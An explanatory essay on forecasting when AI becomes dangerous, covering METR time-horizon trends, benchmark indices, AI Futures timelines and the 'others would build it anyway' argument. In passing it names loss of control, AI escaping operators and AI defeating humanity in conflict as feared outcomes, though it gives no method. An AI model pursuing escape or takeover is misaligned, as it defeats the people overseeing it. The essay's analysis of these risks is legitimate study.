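# Extrapolating AI progress to future danger, and the argument that others would build it anyway

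## The two claims and the terms they use

Many forecasts of danger from artificial intelligence (AI) rest on extrapolation, which means extending a trend beyond the period in which it was measured. A forecaster assumes that recent progress will continue in much the same way and estimates when AI systems will be capable of serious harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping their operators' control.

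Forecasters, and the people who reply to them, often add a second claim, that a company or country that held back would change little because others would build the same systems anyway. This is called the counterfactual argument because it depends on what would happen otherwise. The two claims are logically separate. Someone can expect dangerous systems within three years and still think a slowdown would work, while someone who thinks AI is harmless can oppose a slowdown because rivals would take the business. Together, the claims imply that danger is near and that no single party can do much about it.

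The combination became urgent in 2026, when people who build the most capable systems began to ask for a slower pace. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories described "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. They wanted the ability to slow down but did not call for a stop, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. In September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to slow down now, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed. Much of the political response appealed to competition with China. The Speaker of the US House ruled out a moratorium on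 those grounds, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

### The basic vocabulary

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed minimum of size or computing power, and includes the agents and robots that developers build on such models. A model at the frontier this year may therefore be ordinary in two years, but it will be no less able to do harm. So a rival can build a dangerous system without catching the leader, if it matches an earlier system of the leader's that was already dangerous.

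Developers train these models on data by repeatedly adjusting their weights, the numbers that represent the strength of the connections in a model's neural network (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes. Anthropic, in a paper on the United States and China in 2028, called compute "the most important ingredient" of frontier models. The computing power that goes into AI has grown exponentially since 2012, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Researchers have also found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between inputs such as compute and data and the resulting performance. Scaling laws are one reason to expect a trend in capability to continue as long as the inputs keep growing.

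An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published. Anyone with enough hardware can run it, retrain it or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning the company keeps the weights and sells access. The second 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, an estimate that is now about a year old.

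A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models released years apart. Some measures convert the results into a more intuitive unit. For example, the research organisation METR measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long skilled humans take to do the work. If a quantity like this grows exponentially, its doubling time is how long it takes to double.

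Finally, a laboratory safety framework is a document that sets out what an AI company will do as its models become more dangerous. Such frameworks usually name danger thresholds, which are capability levels that require stronger safeguards, such as tighter security or restricted release. When a company announces that it has crossed a threshold, it means that these precautions are due, and harm may or may not follow.

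### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the whole argument runs as follows.

1. AI capability has risen at a measured rate.
2. The rate will continue.
3. At some level of capability, systems become dangerous.
4. So dangerous systems will exist by a certain date, the one on which the trend reaches that level.
5. If we hold back, others will reach that level anyway.
6. So holding back gains little, or does harm.

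The lines about the date and about holding back are conclusions. The others are premises, and each can be false while the rest are true. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) similarly breaks a well-known danger claim into four subclaims that must all hold. The claim, which is central to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that building superintelligence with current techniques causes catastrophe. Even if all four subclaims hold, the claim is only part of what a government would need to justify shutting down AI development by treaty. Arguments like this are weaker than they seem. A reader who gives each subclaim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about 41% (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). A low figure does not show that AI is safe, because danger might arise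 in some other way.

The first possible problem with extrapolating AI progress to future danger is the choice of what to measure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei observes that within four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. According to a Fudan University summary of Anthropic's June 2026 report, Claude models wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from single digits before early 2025, and the quarterly volume of merged code was roughly eight times its 2024 level. But lines of code are not the same as productivity, as the summary also notes, and neither is the same as the ability to cause harm, so an accurate measure of code output can still be a poor guide to danger.

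Even if the measurement is sound, the rate of progress may change in either direction. Shortages of money, electricity or chips could slow it. But Amodei thinks progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, because AI systems now help to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. If he is right, extrapolating from earlier years gives a date that is too late.

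In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that whether a system can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers install and how they test them. On that view, no level of capability is dangerous in isolation. The date on which a capability curve reaches a supposedly dangerous level would mark when a careless developer's system could cause a certain harm, but the curve cannot show how likely that harm is.

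The claim that others would build it anyway can be false even if everything before it in the argument is true. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines the view that countries should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. It argues that the urgency disappears if rivals aren't planning to build AGI quickly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects more generally to the idea of inevitability, because regulation shapes which uses of a technology make money.

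However, the least cautious actor may determine the outcome for everybody, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls the "unilateralist's curse". If five rivals could each build a dangerous system, and each independently has a 30% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. But the decisions are not independent, because rivals watch and copy one another and sometimes sign agreements, so the real figure could be far lower or higher.

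The last step, from "others will" to "holding back gains little", needs the extra premise that delay has little value. Others might get there a year later, and that year could matter a great deal. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. The stronger conclusion, that holding back does harm, also requires that the developer who gets there instead be worse, either less careful or hostile, and that coming second be very damaging. According to *Against racing to AGI*, people usually think it would be damaging because the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could later contest it. Without that assumption, there is much less reason to fear losing the race.

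### What a counterfactual comparison is

Both "gains little" and "does harm" are comparisons. The effect of a restriction is the difference between the world with it and the world without it at the same moment. Comparing the world before and after the restriction gives a different and often misleading answer.

Displacement is the share of a restricted activity that somebody else carries out instead. For example, two shops in a town each sell 100 bottles of alcohol a week late at night, and growing demand would raise that to 150 each within a year. The council makes the first shop close early. A year later, that shop sells no alcohol late at night, and the second sells 240 bottles a week, 90 of them to customers who would have gone to the first. Displacement is 90 out of 150, or 60%. The rule prevented 60 sales a week, because the two shops would have sold 300 bottles without it, but it would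 look like a failure if the 240 were compared only with the original 200. The claim that others would build it anyway amounts to saying that displacement for AI is close to 100%.

Researchers already make comparisons of this kind on a small scale. Bengio and colleagues describe the uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with an AI system and others attempt it with a baseline such as the internet without AI. The difference between the groups is what the system contributed. No such control group exists for whole companies or countries. Amodei's case for founding Anthropic was that it could lower the overall risk from AI "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". Nobody can check this counterfactual claim directly, because we cannot observe the world without Anthropic.

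For AI, time is often the natural unit for measuring the effect of holding back. Suppose that a leader would reach some danger threshold in January and its nearest follower would reach it in August of the same year. If the leader stops altogether and the follower carries on, the threshold is reached in August instead of January. "Others would build it anyway" and "holding back delayed it by seven months" would then both be true.

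The weak point in the example is the phrase "carries on as before", since the other participants will react to the restriction. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the common intuition that Chinese laboratories would keep roughly their current speed if American ones slowed. Part of that speed comes from what the article calls drafting, after the cyclist who saves effort by riding behind another. Followers learn from the leader's models, use methods the leader has already proven, and buy similar training data later and more cheaply. If the leader slows, they gain less from following. But a follower might also speed up, for instance by winning customers and staff from the leader. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on how the leader slows down.

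### Where the steps pull against each other

The premises interact even if each looks reasonable alone, and the most important interaction concerns the speed of the trend. In an illustrative case, capability on some measure must grow 32-fold, or five doublings, before systems become dangerous, and the leader is six months ahead. If capability doubles every twelve months, danger is five years away, and the leader's systems score about 1.4 times as high as the follower's. If it doubles every three months, danger is fifteen months away, and the leader's systems score four times as high. The ratio is 2 to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time. A faster trend makes the case for slowing down much stronger, but it also makes the lead worth more, which gives the leader more reason not to give it up by slowing down.

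In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei's view that pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier development, "will be limited by the lead" that American companies hold over authoritarian states. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. None of them seemed to have a clear answer, beyond the implicit one that larger is better. But one obvious way to enlarge the lead is to develop American AI faster, including through recursive self-improvement, and the proposed slowdown is meant to restrain that acceleration. A country could in principle keep enlarging its lead and never slow down.

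Belief in the forecast can also change how rivals behave. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, that can either race towards superintelligence or accept a mutual pause. When both are confident that superintelligence is possible, and neither fears a catastrophe enough, the Laggard grows desperate, the Frontrunner grows self-confident, and they race. Moderate uncertainty about whether it can be built widens the range of conditions under which a pause is rational, and a smaller prize for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain. Real governments may not weigh these factors so neatly, but the model suggests that a confident extrapolation can help to make "others will build it" true, because those who believe the forecast have the most reason to hurry.

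The two claims also conflict in different ways depending on which danger the trend is supposed to bring. If the danger is losing control of AI no matter who builds it, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, then reaching the dangerous level before a rival gains nothing, and the charge that holding back "does harm" is much weaker. If the danger is a hostile government with powerful AI, arriving first matters a great deal, but the relevant date is when that government's systems reach the threshold, and a curve fitted to the leader's best models gives the wrong date. People who fear both dangers have to trade one risk against the other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind.

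## How forecasters turn measured progress into dates

Many forecasts of dangerous AI start from METR's time horizon, even when they combine it with something else. To get a date from it, researchers fit a line to past measurements, and then someone decides which later point on the line matters.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure because ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to tracking progress over long periods. The best models soon score close to the maximum on each one, and a score on one benchmark can't be converted into a score on another. Human working time gives a single scale that runs from seconds to days.

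"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies much faster.

Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, then attempted most of the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took a total of 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks there was no usable human time, so the researchers estimated one.

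Next they ran AI agents on the same tasks. An agent is a model combined with software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. Each agent attempted each task about eight times (METR now makes six attempts), and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. If a task had a continuous score, the researchers set a pass mark meant to represent human performance.

Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues described the decline with a logistic curve:

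p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the agent completes the task, t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The researchers know t and the record of successes, and they choose the h and β that best fit that record. When a task is as long as the agent's horizon, the two logarithms cancel, and p is σ(0), which is one half.

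The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the factor is five, an agent with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes would complete 20-minute tasks 80% of the time, 10-minute tasks about 88% of the time and 200-minute tasks about 36% of the time.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it to be how long an AI system can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean an even chance of success on every task of that length. The human times also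 come from people new to the project, and someone who knew the code well would usually be quicker.

### From time horizons to a doubling time

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line:

log h = a + b · (release date)

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals, and the doubling time is log 2 divided by the slope b. The horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from 2025. The fitted line between those years had a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). The researchers trusted the slope more than any single model's horizon, because a batch of unusually easy or hard tasks moves all the horizons in the same direction.

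METR has since revised both the tasks and the estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, raised the number of tasks to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though people had actually timed only five of those 31. It gives three doubling times for three windows:

- Since 2019, 196 days. This figure still uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not measure again.
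- Since 2023, 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161.
- Since 2024, 89 days.

Differences in doubling time produce even larger differences in yearly growth. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold in a year, one that doubles every 131 days grows about sevenfold, and one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold.

Some of the apparent speed comes from a change in the test tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the time horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR considers the new suite an improvement but says the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

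The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its estimates of the doubling time to between four and four and a half months. That is close to METR's figure for the period since 2023, but considerably slower than the pace since 2024.

### A worked projection

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Time Horizon 1.1 put its 50% horizon at 320 minutes, or about 5.33 hours. To reach 167 hours, roughly the time a person works in a month, the horizon would have to grow by a factor of 167 ÷ 5.33, or about 31. That is almost exactly five doublings (2⁵ = 32), which would take about 440 days at the fastest of the three rates, 650 days at the middle one and 976 days at the slowest.

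The same calculation works for a 40-hour working week and a 2,000-hour working year, which *The Customer Is the Builder* also uses as milestones. The dates below come from extending each rate, starting from Claude Opus 4.5.

| Window for the trend | Doubling time | 40 hours | 167 hours | 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | June 2027 | July 2028 | mid-2030 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | December 2026 | September 2027 | December 2028 |
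| Since 2024 | 89 days | August 2026 | February 2027 | December 2027 |

The choice of window alone moves the date for a month-long task by almost eighteen months. It moves the date for a year-long task by more, about two and a half years, because each extra doubling widens the gap. A four-month doubling time would put the month-long task in July 2027.

The starting point is also uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. At the middle rate, models would reach the month-long task in January 2028 starting from the low end and in April 2027 starting from the high end. The 320-minute estimate predates a correction METR made in March 2026. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody can use those tasks to check whether a model has reached 40 hours.

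Kwa and colleagues projected a later date than any of these. Their central estimate for the month-long task was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They extended the long-run fitted line, while the projection above starts from a recent model that lies above that line, so even its slowest rate gives an earlier date. They also tried the trend for 2024 and 2025 alone, which put about half the probability in 2027 or earlier. They had little confidence in this result because it was based on only seven frontier models.

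Forecasters usually express the uncertainty by resampling. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, redraws its sample of models 10,000 times, fits a line each time and reports the range of dates on which the lines cross each milestone. This range reflects which models happen to be in the sample but leaves out the uncertainty in METR's tasks and any change in the trend itself, so the paper presents its dates as extrapolations. Kwa and colleagues similarly said that their own interval left out most of their uncertainty.

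A projection of this kind can quickly go out of date. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, from early 2026, a METR researcher started from the 2019 to 2025 trend, which implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. About a month after making her forecasts, she already thought they were much too conservative.

### Combining many benchmarks

METR's horizon depends on one collection of tasks. An alternative is to combine all existing benchmark results, even though no two models have been tested on quite the same set of benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI publishes on a different numerical scale.

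The technique comes from educational testing, where statisticians call it item-response theory. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Ho and colleagues assume that model m scores on benchmark b as follows:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers choose the values that best fit all 1,324 scores together, excluding models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

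Researchers can compare two models that never took the same test if a third model shares a test with each. Suppose model A scores 27% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 73%. If α is 1, B is about two units more capable than A. On a harder benchmark, B scores 27% and model C scores 73%, so C is about two units above B. C is therefore about four units above A, even though A and C share no benchmark. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, and Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark.

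METR's method is closely related to that of Ho and colleagues. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, describes METR's method as item-response theory with human time as the explanatory variable. METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people need to complete it. Ho and colleagues estimate difficulty from the models' scores, so their index does not assume that longer tasks are harder, but its units have no meaning on their own.

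On this scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To give the units a meaning, Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts capability into METR's time horizon:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C_m − 4.58)

The result appears to be in minutes. For GPT-5, at 2.65 units, the formula gives about three hours, compared with the two hours and 18 minutes that METR had measured at the time. Because the formula is exponential, the horizon has a constant doubling time if the index grows steadily. An increase of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so it doubles in a little over four months, though the paper's main text rounds this to around five.

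Ho and colleagues extended the line to October 2028 and got about 4.4 units, which they converted to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These seem to be calendar weeks of 168 hours, because the formula gives about 1,900 hours at 4.4 units, whereas 17 working weeks would be only 680. A week on their scale is therefore about as long as a working month on METR's. Readers who miss this will overestimate how much the two projections disagree, since 1,900 hours in October 2028 is close to the table's middle row.

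The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the conversion formula uses METR's own data. The formula also covers only models with horizons of up to a few hours, and the forecast extends it to a working year, so one extrapolation rests on another. A single number for capability also leaves out differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than expected from their index on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

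### Adding AI's effect on its own research

Both methods above extend a trend line without modeling its causes. The AI Futures Project tries to model them, particularly recursive self-improvement.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) centres on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better software. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given capability, effective compute doubles. More chips and more researchers raise effective compute, which makes AI models more capable. More capable models then do more of the coding and later more of the research, so software improves faster and effective compute grows faster. The forecast's three stages are automating coding, automating research taste (the judgement about which experiments are worth running) and the intelligence explosion.

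The group's main milestone for the first stage is the Automated Coder, an AI system good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model needs an estimate of how much effective compute that takes, which the group originally made by choosing a time horizon to correspond to an Automated Coder. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows which time horizon does, or whether any finite one does.

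Forecasters also disagree about whether growth is superexponential, meaning that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. With a first doubling of four months and each later one 10% shorter, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. One parameter in the AI Futures model controls this, and changing it could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The AI Futures model has 33 parameters, while METR's simpler model has eight.

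In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues therefore added two other ways to locate the milestone. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up. They assume that uplift minus 1, the part AI contributes, grows exponentially.

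Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, put the current uplift at 2 and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, and estimated that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028 when counted from August 2026. The date depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, which would delay the milestone until spring 2030. Anthropic's staff had estimated a fourfold uplift in a survey, which would bring it forward to September 2027.

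Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weak evidence, because the same three people guessed the parameters for all three forecasts, and they acknowledge they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

#### The current medians

The group's published dates have moved several times in a year. *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that in April Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The August update shortened the forecasts slightly. Brendan Halstead, publishing his forecast for the first time, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, after judging the model's figures overconfident. The group also found that actual progress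 was roughly 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

METR published a report on Anthropic after four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company with access to internal data, including results from unreleased models. They concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, improvement was 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

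Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded within days. They calculated that AI was already speeding up progress as much as *AI 2027* had predicted it would five months later. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. An AI system reaches that level when a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of such a system arriving before 2029.

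The evidence for the faster rate is hard to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and METR warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years it used for comparison. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%.

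All these dates depend on a condition that people often leave out when they repeat them. The group's August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the November ones assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecasts are therefore not evidence that a slowdown would fail, because they assume there won't be one.

### Putting danger on the line

Forecasters have to choose which point on a curve counts as dangerous, and their reasons are usually much less precise than the curve's fit to the data. Kwa and colleagues chose a working month for two reasons. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had argued that AI able to outperform people on month-long tasks would exceed human performance at things like founding startups and making scientific discoveries. A month is also about how long a new employee takes to start being useful, so a system with that horizon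 might be able to pick up context as an employee does. They concluded that they could not rule out catastrophic harm from such a system, which is a much weaker claim than that it would be dangerous.

The choice of danger threshold can affect the forecast date as much as the choice of trend. At the 131-day doubling rate, someone who thinks danger begins with year-long tasks will get a date 15 months later than someone who thinks it begins with month-long ones. The date also depends on whether a benchmark hour equals an hour of real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that it does not, and that the charts overstate how long a task AI can handle inside companies.

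The AI Futures milestones avoid part of this difficulty because they describe what a company would do. The definition of an Automated Coder doesn't include any harm. The milestone is linked to risk because an Automated Coder would speed up AI research, and much more capable systems would follow before people had time to make them safe.

A forecaster can also place a laboratory's danger threshold on the trend line. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, which concerns the speed of progress itself. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed this threshold after she read METR's report.

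*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends a more cautious use of the same idea. It recommends that governments treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, and agree in advance on observable events that would make them reconsider, such as AI systems autonomously completing software projects that last several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Planners can use these triggers without trusting any particular date.

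Public warnings tend to go further than any of these milestones. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She adds that she expects the resulting systems to be able to develop novel weapons very quickly and defeat humanity easily in a conflict. The timing comes from extending a trend, but the claim about weapons and conflict is a separate judgement that no benchmark score or time horizon measures.

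## What the fitted curves assume, and what reanalysis found

Predicting a date from a trend line assumes that the curve will keep its shape, that an hour of task length means the same thing all along the scale, and that the causes of past progress will continue. Researchers have tested all three assumptions, mostly with METR's published data. So far they have found little sign of a plateau, but the measurements are much less precise than they appear in the plots.

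### The shape of the curve

Growth that eventually stops can look exponential for years. The usual example is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that grows exponentially at first, rises fastest at its midpoint (the inflection point) and then levels off. Kwa and colleagues had tried a sigmoid on their data and put the inflection point far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, put it in the past, on 6 June 2025. Their curve has this form:

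h = γ · σ(δ₁ · d + δ₂)

Here h is a model's 50% time horizon, d is its release date, and γ is the ceiling that the horizon approaches. The two δ terms set when the curve rises and how steeply. The fit uses 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025.

The result depends heavily on how a researcher counts errors. METR fits a line to the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two matters equally for a weak model and a strong one. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. A curve that makes GPT-2's two-second horizon a hundred times too long is off by only about three minutes, while one that misses GPT-5's 138-minute horizon by a tenth is off by 14 minutes. Their sigmoid therefore has to follow the newest models closely, but it can be badly wrong about the early ones and add little to the total error. The newest horizons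 rose in roughly a straight line when plotted in minutes, and the middle of a sigmoid is also roughly straight.

The sigmoid fitted by Ge and colleagues has a much lower mean squared error than METR's exponential, 27 compared with 340. Its typical miss is about 5 minutes instead of 18. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair. They fitted their curve to minimise exactly this error, while METR minimised a different one. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and they scored both curves on the same data they had used for fitting.

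They also offer a reason why growth might level off. In their account, two technologies produced the recent gains. The first is the base model, which improves with more data and larger size. The second is reasoning, in which developers train a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview introduced it in September 2024. The two multiply each other:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

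Each part follows its own sigmoid over time, and the reasoning part is zero for models without reasoning. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The second sigmoid rises as the first levels off, so the total keeps looking exponential for a while. The combined curve stays close to METR's long-run projection until about July 2026 and then flattens.

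Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several staggered sigmoids behaves this way in general: it grows exponentially at first, grows more slowly between the inflection points, and plateaus after the last. The proof can't settle the dispute, because it assumes that every component levels off and no new one appears. If researchers find another technique as important as reasoning, the product will keep rising. Ge and colleagues accept this and leave it to people who know the field better to judge whether such a breakthrough is likely.

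Their stated aim was to show that a plateau fits the data about as well as continued exponential growth, which they also consider plausible. The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract repeats that the goal is to show how fragile existing forecasts are. Jonas Moss also argued, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), that the measurements alone aren't enough to distinguish between different growth curves.

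#### Checking the sigmoid against later models

Newer models provide an out-of-sample check on the fitted sigmoid. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here falls around June 2025, so the ceiling is about twice the horizon of models released around then. On METR's original tasks, o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 94 minutes and Grok 4 (July 2025) had one of 109 minutes, which implies a ceiling of between three and four hours.

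Claude Opus 4.5 was already available when the paper appeared, and it exceeded this ceiling. Anthropic released it in the same month as the last model in the dataset, and it reached 289 minutes, nearly five hours, on the same original tasks. Its 95% interval runs from 110 minutes to 21 hours, so this result is only suggestive. But METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at just under 12 hours, and METR later put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

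METR changed its tasks in between, which accounts for some of the difference. But even if the sigmoid's ceiling is raised by 55%, as much as GPT-5's horizon rose under the new tasks, it is still under six hours, about half the figure for Claude Opus 4.6. The most cautious estimates for Opus 4.6, described below, are close to that raised ceiling, so the case against the sigmoid depends partly on Mythos Preview, which METR's tasks can barely measure.

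METR's long-run exponential also underestimated progress. On the new tasks, o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes. At one doubling every 196 days, it would have reached a little under six hours by the time Claude Opus 4.6 came out ten months later. The faster rates METR measured since 2023 and since 2024 give about 10 and 20 hours, and the actual result fell between them. A projection from a single model is crude, but progress over those ten months was clearly faster than the long-run trend and showed no sign of the predicted levelling off.

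The two-part model has not been properly tested. It agrees with METR's long-run projection until July 2026, so it shared that projection's underestimate, and the two differ only after that. METR's plot ends before then, with Claude Mythos in May 2026, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

#### How long a trend should last

People who doubt extrapolations often point out that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts this but replies that people can't tell from it when the curve will flatten. He compares Ge and colleagues to UN forecasters who kept expecting falling birth rates to flatten out, and to energy forecasters who kept expecting the growth of solar power to level off.

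Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand the process behind it. Where nobody does, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. He dates the current trend from 2019, seven years before he wrote, and his numbers match this formula:

P(the trend lasts at least s more years) = 7 / (7 + s)

There is a 50% chance that the trend lasts another seven years, and a 22% chance that it ends within two.

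The rule is very sensitive to the starting date. Alexander measures from when the trend last changed. Ho and colleagues, who built the benchmark index described earlier, found that the pace of progress changed in April 2024. Counting from then, the trend is about two years old, so the rule gives a 50% chance that it changes again within another two years. Lindy's law doesn't predict whether that change would be a slowdown or a further acceleration.

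### The meaning of the yardstick

Even if the curve keeps its shape, equal steps on the vertical axis of METR's plot may not be equal steps in ability. The statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian examined this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's 228 tasks and results from 26 AI models. They do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

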